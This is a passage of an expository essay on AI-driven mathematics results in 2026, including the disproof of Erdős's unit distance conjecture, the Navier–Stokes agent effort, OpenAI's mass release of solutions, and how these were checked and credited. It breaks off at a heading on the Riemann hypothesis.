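Two grid points are √k apart if one is a steps across and b steps up from the other and a² + b² = k. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and a and b can swap places or change sign, a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. For k = 1,105 it has 32. Both 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and each further prime of this kind doubles the number of points at distance √k. It also multiplies k by that prime, and the grid needs roughly k points for the distance to fit, so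 as the primes get larger, the grid must grow by a larger factor for each doubling. With k chosen this way, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance √k, where c is a constant, so the exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better than this, except by replacing c with a larger constant. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem's history. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3) pairs, or about a thousand pairs per point for a billion points. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the public list of Erdős's problems, adds that most of them probably tried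 to prove the conjecture, because Erdős was sure it was true.

### What chatbots could do a few months earlier

The First Proof challenge, a set of ten unpublished problems, gives a rough picture of what models could do in February 2026. Kolda, who contributed one of the problems, says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that such questions would normally require at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge. Public chatbots solved two, in line with the two or three clearly correct answers that Litt told Scientific American he had expected.

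The companies claimed better results for models they had not released. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says that a model still in training solved two problems at first and at least three more as its training continued. OpenAI initially thought a proof of problem 2 was correct, but withdrew it after outside mathematicians examined it. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The Stack reports that they kept no clear records of the transcripts. A hostile blog post, *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, accuses Google of reaching its six solutions by breaking a rule that allowed only one attempt per question.

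Checking was slow. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that only one First Proof solution had been checked in Lean and that the status of some others was still unclear. He also wrote that current models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. So the confirmed results were a handful in specialist areas, and people had helped to obtain some of them.

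### Liam Price's problem

In April a chatbot solved a better-known problem with almost no human help. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, liked to give Erdős's problems to ChatGPT. According to a reader who posted the chat in the Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet and warned it that the proof might need creative ideas. The model answered after 80 minutes.

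Problem 1196 on Bloom's list concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that the sum of 1/(n log n) over the numbers n in such a set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman had proved an upper bound of about 1.399.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, explains the method in hindsight. A primitive set contains at most one number from any decreasing sequence in which each number divides the one before. So if a random process generates such sequences, the probabilities that it passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. The task, roughly, is to find a process that passes through each n with probability at least 1/(n log n).

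Much of the earlier work had implicitly divided each number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This rule favours numbers without large prime factors, which weakens the estimate. The model's proof amounts to dividing at random by a prime or a power of a prime, with probabilities given by ratios of logarithms. From 12 the next number is 4 with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.44, and 6 or 3 with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.28 each. Dividing this way removes the bias and lowers the limit to 1.

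The formula behind these probabilities was standard in related parts of mathematics. Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman calls the raw proof quite poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. Tao, Price, Lichtman and five others have used the proof's idea, with varying help from AI, to settle three more open conjectures.

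### The disproof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, so the exponent does not have to fall towards 1 as n grows.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* describes the process as completely automated. An AI system wrote the prompt, which asked for either a proof or a disproof and ruled out partial progress. An AI grading system rated the model's answer as very likely correct before people studied it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians confirmed it, and nine of them published a shorter version with their reflections.

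### How the construction works

The construction gets its doublings from the same source as Erdős's grid, but it does not need a larger prime for each one. The grid point (a, b) can be treated as the number a + bi, where i² = −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Some ordinary primes are the product of two Gaussian integers that are mirror images of each other, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both lie √65 from zero. Each extra prime that splits this way doubles the number of choices, but Erdős needed a new and larger prime each time.

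The same primes can give more doublings in a larger number system. A number field consists of the fractions, the roots of some polynomial, and all the numbers that can be made from them by arithmetic. For example, the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2, in which the prime 7 splits as (3 + √2)(3 − √2). In a field of degree f, a prime can split into as many as f factors. If the prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, adding i to the field splits each of those factors again into two mirror images. So t such primes that split completely give tf pairs, and there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one factor from each pair. The new construction fixes the primes and lets f grow.

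The choices have to be turned into steps of length 1. In most of these fields factorisation is not unique, and a choice of factors may not correspond to a number. The choices fall into h classes, where h is the class number, so at least one class contains at least 2^(tf)/h choices. The ratio of two choices in the same class corresponds to a number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of length exactly 1, just as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does.

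The proof next chooses the points. In a large field, even the elements that resemble whole numbers crowd together. For example, 99 − 70√2 is about 0.005, so a disc in the plane contains infinitely many of these elements. But replacing √2 with −√2 gives 99 + 70√2, which is about 198. The proof therefore gives each number f coordinates, one for each way of exchanging the roots like this, and keeps only the numbers whose coordinates all lie inside a disc of radius R. Only finitely many remain, as long as their denominators are bounded. The special steps have length 1 in every coordinate, so if R is large, few of them lead out of the disc in any one coordinate. Finally, the proof plots each point using only its first coordinate. No two points coincide, and each step still has length 1.

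The number of points, n, is now at most some constant to the power f, and the number of partners each point can reach in a single step is a smaller constant to the power f. Suppose there were at most 1,000^f points with 2^f partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have at least about n^0.1 partners, however large n became.

This works only if the class number h does not cancel the gain. Larger fields usually have larger class numbers, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which h grows no faster than H^f, for some H smaller than 2^t. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplied the main tool by showing that some towers of fields, in which each field contains the one before, never end. The symmetries of a tower form a group with d generators (symmetries from which all the others can be built) and r relations (equations between the generators). If r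 is at most d²/4, the group is infinite and so is the tower.

Forcing a prime to split throughout the tower adds a few relations, but the number allowed grows with the square of d. The model started from ℓ primes, which gives d of at least ℓ − 1, and forced about d²/100 other primes to split. The gain grows like 2^(ℓ²/100), while H grows only like e^(constant × ℓ log ℓ), so the gain exceeds H for large enough ℓ.

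Will Sawin simplified this step after reading the proof. He saw that one splitting prime is enough if the choices include higher powers of its factors. Alon and colleagues give an example built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, with 101 as the prime that splits. It has five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower qualifies. Their exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raises it to 1.014. Even with that exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the ordinary grid's 2n only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹.

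### Known tools and a new use

The proof's main tools all come from algebraic number theory, the study of number fields, a subject few people working on the problem knew well. The towers of number fields it uses were sixty years old. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used the same kind of argument about ideal classes for another purpose, and coding theorists had used such towers to construct codes and sphere packings.

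The new part was using fields of ever higher degree for a problem about points in a plane, and working out that the steps, the window and the class number fit together. Sawin explains why this was hard to see. If you replace the Gaussian integers with any other suitable field, keep that field fixed and enlarge the window, you get exactly Erdős's old bound, so the choice of field seems not to matter and there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields.

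Jacob Tsimerman came close to finding the counterexample. He had briefly looked for one using number fields of bounded degree and had thought of letting the degree grow, but he found that idea "very scary" because such calculations often don't work out. Even someone who knows the general plan must still decide how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to require. Tsimerman therefore warns against calling the finished proof obvious.

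Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related earlier work. Such omissions by a human author would suggest that they found the ideas independently, but a model has in some sense read everything. It is hard to tell how much of the argument the model recombined from memory and how much it worked out, and its reasoning only partly resolves this.

### How the model got there

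OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarizes the model's working. It begins with a long series of failures. For instance, the model took d unit steps in unrelated directions and formed all 2^d sums of them. With 20 steps this gives about a million points and ten unit-distance pairs per point, which is better than a plain grid but, for large n, worse than Erdős's construction. Roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1) did not beat Erdős's construction either, and powers of (3 + 4i)/5 led back to it.

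The turning point came when the model made the general observation that the points of a best possible arrangement can always have coordinates that are roots of polynomials, perhaps of enormous degree. It found no use for this at first, but then suggested that the enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples and that number fields needed a closer look. Arul Shankar, who studied the working, reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, went through ideas quickly, and became quite methodical once it had the crucial idea.

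The model therefore narrowed the search mostly by its own judgment about what to try next. The prompt had allowed for a disproof but did not hint at one. The search was open-ended in that nobody had listed its possible steps, and the model discarded whole approaches instead of checking cases. The problem came from Erdős, and the proof combines concepts and definitions from the literature without depending on a new definition. This is weaker evidence of abstraction-building than Price's case, in which the argument became a method for other problems.

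The model also seems to have kept track of its plan by itself. OpenAI says it did not build a scaffold to search through proof strategies. In its published original answer, the model fixes the sizes of the tower and of the set of splitting primes early so that an inequality several steps later will hold. This planning covered an argument of only about three pages, and Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly partly because the argument was so short.

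OpenAI predicts that the same abilities will help in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, but the evidence in its announcement is a mathematical proof. The breadth that mattered was within mathematics, since the model joined two of its branches. One reader of Marcus's blog guessed that training on research papers and mathematics textbooks would have been enough to produce the proof. Nobody seems to have tested this, and if it is true, the case does not support the strict reading.

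### Whether the result was as hard as it was famous

Many mathematicians were impressed. Gowers called the solution a milestone and said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Litt, who is often critical of claims about AI, called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

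In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, called the result "clearly impressive" but asked readers to view it with scepticism. In the comments, a reader who claimed to be a mathematician wrote that the proof was about as difficult as AI solutions to less famous Erdős problems, and that it felt like settling Goldbach's conjecture by finding a counterexample.

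The comparison with Goldbach's conjecture is misleading. A single even number could refute it, but the unit distance conjecture allows any constant C, so no finite arrangement can refute it. Disproving the unit distance conjecture, like proving it, required a general proof. The model had to prove a theorem about infinitely many arrangements, including that the right fields exist.

The claim about difficulty is harder to judge because it depends on how hard the earlier problem was. Price's proof of that problem takes less than a page, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), and Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", Erdős's name for the most elegant proofs. The unit distance proof looks harder to find because it needs several ingredients whose sizes have to match, though the problem's fame is not evidence of that difficulty.

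Gowers has a more careful version of the doubt. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of growing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which introduced unexpected tools, would need a much longer list.

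Tsimerman's experience suggests that even with a short list of hints, a lot of work can remain. He was already following the first two hints and had thought of part of the third but made no progress, though he did not work on the problem for long. Wood believes that a group of experts like the one that wrote the companion paper would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent on the model's solution. She may be right, but she also says that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

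Another commenter claimed, without evidence, that OpenAI's researchers had tuned the model to this problem. The published prompt and original answer are some evidence against this. But the model is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the run and have to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

### The problems that suit a machine

The more serious objection is about selection. OpenAI says it ran the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without saying how many, or how many it failed to solve. Suppose it tried 300 problems and had a 1 per cent chance of solving each. The probability of solving at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, so one success is compatible with a very low success rate. OpenAI did test how often its models could solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it knew they could. Wood makes the same point about AI in general, since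 published successes leave out the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong.

Accounts of Price's case also leave out the failed attempts. He and his friend Kevin Barreto had been giving ChatGPT problems from Bloom's list, at first chosen at random. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

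Both solved problems also suited a machine, because specialists had settled on a wrong belief or a standard first move, and the missing tool was well known elsewhere in mathematics. Bloom writes that a person would have needed time to spend on the unit distance problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, confidence that number fields would help, and enough knowledge of class field theory (the part of number theory behind the towers). Few people had all four. A model is trained on the number theory and can try an unlikely approach without risking a month of a researcher's time.

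The unit distance problem was not an easy one that everyone had neglected, although people had neglected the possibility of disproving the conjecture. On 16 April, a month before the machine's disproof was announced, Bloom included the problem in a "Top 10 Erdős Problems", partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were trivialities.

Selection matters most for claims about other kinds of work. Bloom told Physics World that, to his knowledge, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at Axiom Math, said that building theories was "completely out of reach right now". Litt's field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, consists largely of long research programmes, and he thinks a clever argument rarely settles a well-known problem there without new theory. He said in May that AI had had minimal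 effect on the field so far, but he expected that to change before long. Gowers was betting that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

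## OpenAI's results of autumn 2026

The unit distance proof left two gaps in the evidence. OpenAI had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve, and an argument of about three pages reveals little about the ability to plan long projects. OpenAI's results from the following autumn help fill both gaps. In September, a group of about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can use tools and work through many steps) settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In October, OpenAI published results on hundreds of other open problems, which had needed far less computing on average, and it added results on several famous ones by late November.

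### What the Navier–Stokes proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration, which are differences in pressure, friction (ν measures the viscosity) and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation keeps the density constant. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

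The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements for its Navier–Stokes prize. In A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, some flow breaks down, and a smooth outside force may act on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and a vortex spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. The proof does not settle whether a flow can break down with no outside force.

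Allowing a force may seem to make the problem trivial. Any velocity at all satisfies the first equation if f is defined as whatever remains after adding up the other terms. But if the velocity blows up, the remainder usually does too, and then the force itself is no longer smooth. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, shows the difference:

- If u = 1/(1 − t), the speed becomes infinite at t = 1. Both du/dt and u² equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and f = 0.
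- If u = 2/(1 − t), the speed also becomes infinite, but du/dt = 2/(1 − t)² while u² = 4/(1 − t)². Now f = −2/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite as well.

The Navier–Stokes proof needs the first kind of behaviour. The acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity terms all become enormous, and they have to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

People had already found a promising way to do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. The two stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows into a "cascade" that blows up, while most researchers were simulating possible blowups on computers and then bounding the errors. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Each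 layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, so the result did not meet the prize conditions. The remaining task was to build a cascade with a smooth total force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It gave its agents all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members exchanged messages. Some groups received statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

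OpenAI also gave the agents some problems it considered easier. One was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They occasionally used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful findings with other groups. About 88 hours after the launch, one group had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

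The search used a strategy from the literature. OpenAI's staff did part of the planning over the four days, since they chose the intermediate goal and decided where to concentrate the effort. OpenAI says the staff added no mathematics of their own, because the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results.

The effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, and Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars. The success doesn't by itself show that working together helped the agents, because if 10,000 independent attempts each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI says the winning group had received findings from other groups, which suggests that sharing helped, but it reports no comparison with agents that worked alone.

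### The dispute over unpublished work

The rumour concerned Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related equations. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to that work. OpenAI denies that either saw it before its release and says the proofs differ significantly, but concedes it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

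Outsiders can't check whether the drafts influenced the model. If they did, people contributed more to the proof than OpenAI's account suggests. Either way, the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was a large human contribution that nobody disputes, and OpenAI had learned from the rumour that problems of this kind might be within reach.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

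### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI put hundreds of manuscripts in a public repository. Counts vary because some are of manuscripts and others are of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest account and links to the repository for details. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, counts "more than 350" findings, which is close to the number of problems. The figures in the table are as of 10 October, and the approximate numbers of problems are the percentages applied to 372.

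| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Manuscripts on those problems | 722 |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved fully | 63 per cent, or about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27 per cent, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42 per cent, or about 156 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
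| Proofs repaired | 14 |

As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues consider the number of repairs normal for research mathematics. That judgment seems fair, although four days was hardly enough time for specialists to read 722 papers.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI cannot have used another swarm of 10,000 agents. By that estimate, a typical October result used about as much computing as a single agent in the Navier–Stokes effort. The amount varied between results, and OpenAI says that its most famous one, on the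 Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. It is also hard to know what people contributed, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The three-hour average also leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI left them out in August too, when it claimed to have solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For October the number of attempts is known, and 4,000 attempts produced 234 full solutions. If a failure cost as much as a success, each full solution took about 17 times the average, or about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro and $1,700 to $17,000. That is still at least a hundred times cheaper than the Navier–Stokes proof.

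### One model across many fields

The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics. In number theory, the model proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a sliver along the strip's edges that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new 199-page proof excludes them wherever the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. It comes with a Lean proof whose statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean.

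Another paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The paper gives the model's claimed proof that none exists for solutions in fractions either. The usual plan was to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but the 62-page proof avoids this step. It depends on two other unconfirmed papers from the same release, both in arithmetic geometry, an area where Litt had seen only minimal effect from AI as of May.

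Specialists in other fields reported similar surprises in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory, which studies symmetry, and found almost all the major open problems in his field there, though the Whitehead conjecture was still open. Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen of the problems. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly.

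Roman Sauer's reaction is more informative about how the model works. He has a technique for replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object that is divided into layers and needs to vary only in a weak, "measurable" sense. The idea comes from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. Sauer had used the technique in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. He found the technique and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says "could not be farther apart".

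People had invented the technique and already used it in unexpected places, and the model recognised two more. This is transfer, but only within mathematics. A system that tried every known technique on every problem would also find such matches, but the model used at most 20 million tokens per problem. That is too few to work through the whole literature in any depth, so it must have had some sense of which techniques were worth trying.

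Gowers had thought a machine might find counterexamples by luck. This could explain only a minority of the October results, since 78 of the 372 are counterexamples and the rest prove or disprove a general statement in some other way.

These 372 successes come from a single model, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence for the practical reading. They show only that the model can solve a wide range of mathematical problems.

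### The nine in ten that it did not solve

The model produced a published result for about 9 per cent of the problems and a claimed full solution for about 6 per cent. Wilton had complained that OpenAI did not share how it chose the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 largely resolves the complaint about failures and partly meets the objection about selection that applied to the unit distance proof, but it does not show how OpenAI chose the problems.

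A success rate of 6 per cent would be astonishing for a mathematician who spent a few hours on each problem, so it is weak evidence against generality. But broad knowledge and a few hours of computing were usually not enough. Some of the remaining problems may need more computing, as Navier–Stokes did, while others may need ideas that the model cannot find with any feasible amount of computing. The total does not distinguish between the two groups. The choice of problems can also affect the success rate more than the choice of system. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with one of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

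Bolzano, an open scaffold, solved about 200 of roughly 3,800 problems, or 5 per cent. OpenAI's rate of full solutions was similar, but this may be a coincidence, since the two lists of problems could differ greatly in difficulty. Still, OpenAI's unreleased model is not the only system to have solved a few hundred problems out of several thousand.

### Later results and their checking

On 26 October OpenAI announced results on three more famous problems. The first was the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns Kakeya sets in ordinary space instead of AlphaEvolve's grids. These sets contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. They can have zero area, but according to the conjecture they must still have the full dimension of the space. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof in every dimension. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026),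 the proof establishes the stronger local smoothing conjecture, which also settles a third problem, the Stein restriction conjecture.

The second result was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns formulas like the one for Pythagorean triples, in which each clause has three variables. Checking every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but theorists assumed that the worst-case time must grow at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. If the disproof is right, then for any c above zero, however small, there is a method that takes at most about 2^(cn) steps. This need not help with formulas of practical size, and it does not show that the problem is easy.

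The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The Millennium Prize Problem requires a proof that the quantum theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, with no simplifying approximations, and a proof that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first.

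In November OpenAI turned to lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can beat a certain speed. One concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for determinants of any size, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists for permanents, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November Anthropic published a proof, and OpenAI published its own later the same day.

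The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that computing an n × n permanent takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. This is n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). If c were 1, the power would be about 2.4 for n = 1 million and 6.1 for n = 10^100. The power grows very slowly but eventually passes any fixed number, which is all that Valiant's conjecture requires. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, far more than either bound.

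Aaronson says the two proofs look similar, from what little he understands so far. Both compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The models may have found the most natural route independently or learned from the same literature.

A day later OpenAI claimed to have found the exact exponent for matrix multiplication. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps to multiply two n × n matrices. OpenAI's October release had reduced the exponent to 9/4, and the new paper proves that no method can do better. In a second post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A scored search like AlphaEvolve's could not have produced such a proof.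 Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework from the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers in any number of dimensions. If so, the reuse that Sauer noticed was not an isolated case.

The table gives the state of checking on 25 November.

| Result | Checking |
|---|---|
| Kakeya conjecture | OpenAI released the proof in October for experts to study |
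| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI released the disproof in October; Aaronson treats it as correct |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Lean proof; a committee of five physicists accepted it after adding tests of its own |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean proofs from both companies; no documented full check by people |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Lean proof of the main claim, one day after publication |

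Anthropic states in the documentation for its VP ≠ VNP proof that no human mathematician has checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean proofs.

The Yang–Mills case shows how that confidence could be misplaced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. On 25 November they released OpenAI's remaining material on related theories and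 marked it as unassessed.

### Who keeps the plan in a long proof

According to Castelvecchi, models in May could write proofs of at most three or four pages. By November there was a Yang–Mills proof of 1,147 pages, with about a million lines of Lean. A proof this long has to establish many intermediate results and combine them correctly much later, and Lean has checked that they are combined correctly.

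The proof followed an existing route. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacles in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala says the result shows that models can carry out long and difficult arguments when the target is fixed, a strategy exists and a computer can verify the answer.

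The timetable fits this view. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The models therefore sustained a very long task for more than five weeks after writing the proof. Translating a finished proof requires a lot of organisation, but the work can follow the order of the proof.

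Scaffolds can also make up for a model's weaknesses in planning. The developers of QED, another open scaffold, found that models abandoned their strategies in the middle of a proof. Such a model may have the skills for every step and still fail, unless something outside it keeps it to the plan. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the groups, the merged findings and OpenAI's staff could all help with this. For the cheaper October results, the model probably had to keep to the plan with less help.

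Researchers outside the companies have had similar experiences on a smaller scale. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for a decades-old problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. They write that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the argument.

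Proving the mass gap would be a harder test of planning. Witten knows of no starting point comparable to Balaban's programme and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". A model that found a proof would have to choose most of the intermediate goals itself.

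## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

Six weeks after OpenAI published its weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's language model, Claude. OpenAI says that its staff added no mathematics to its Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work. Before Alpöge's proof, people worried about advanced AI had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous. His proof therefore bears on how much a person still contributes and on what success in mathematics implies about ability elsewhere.

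### The hypothesis in plain terms

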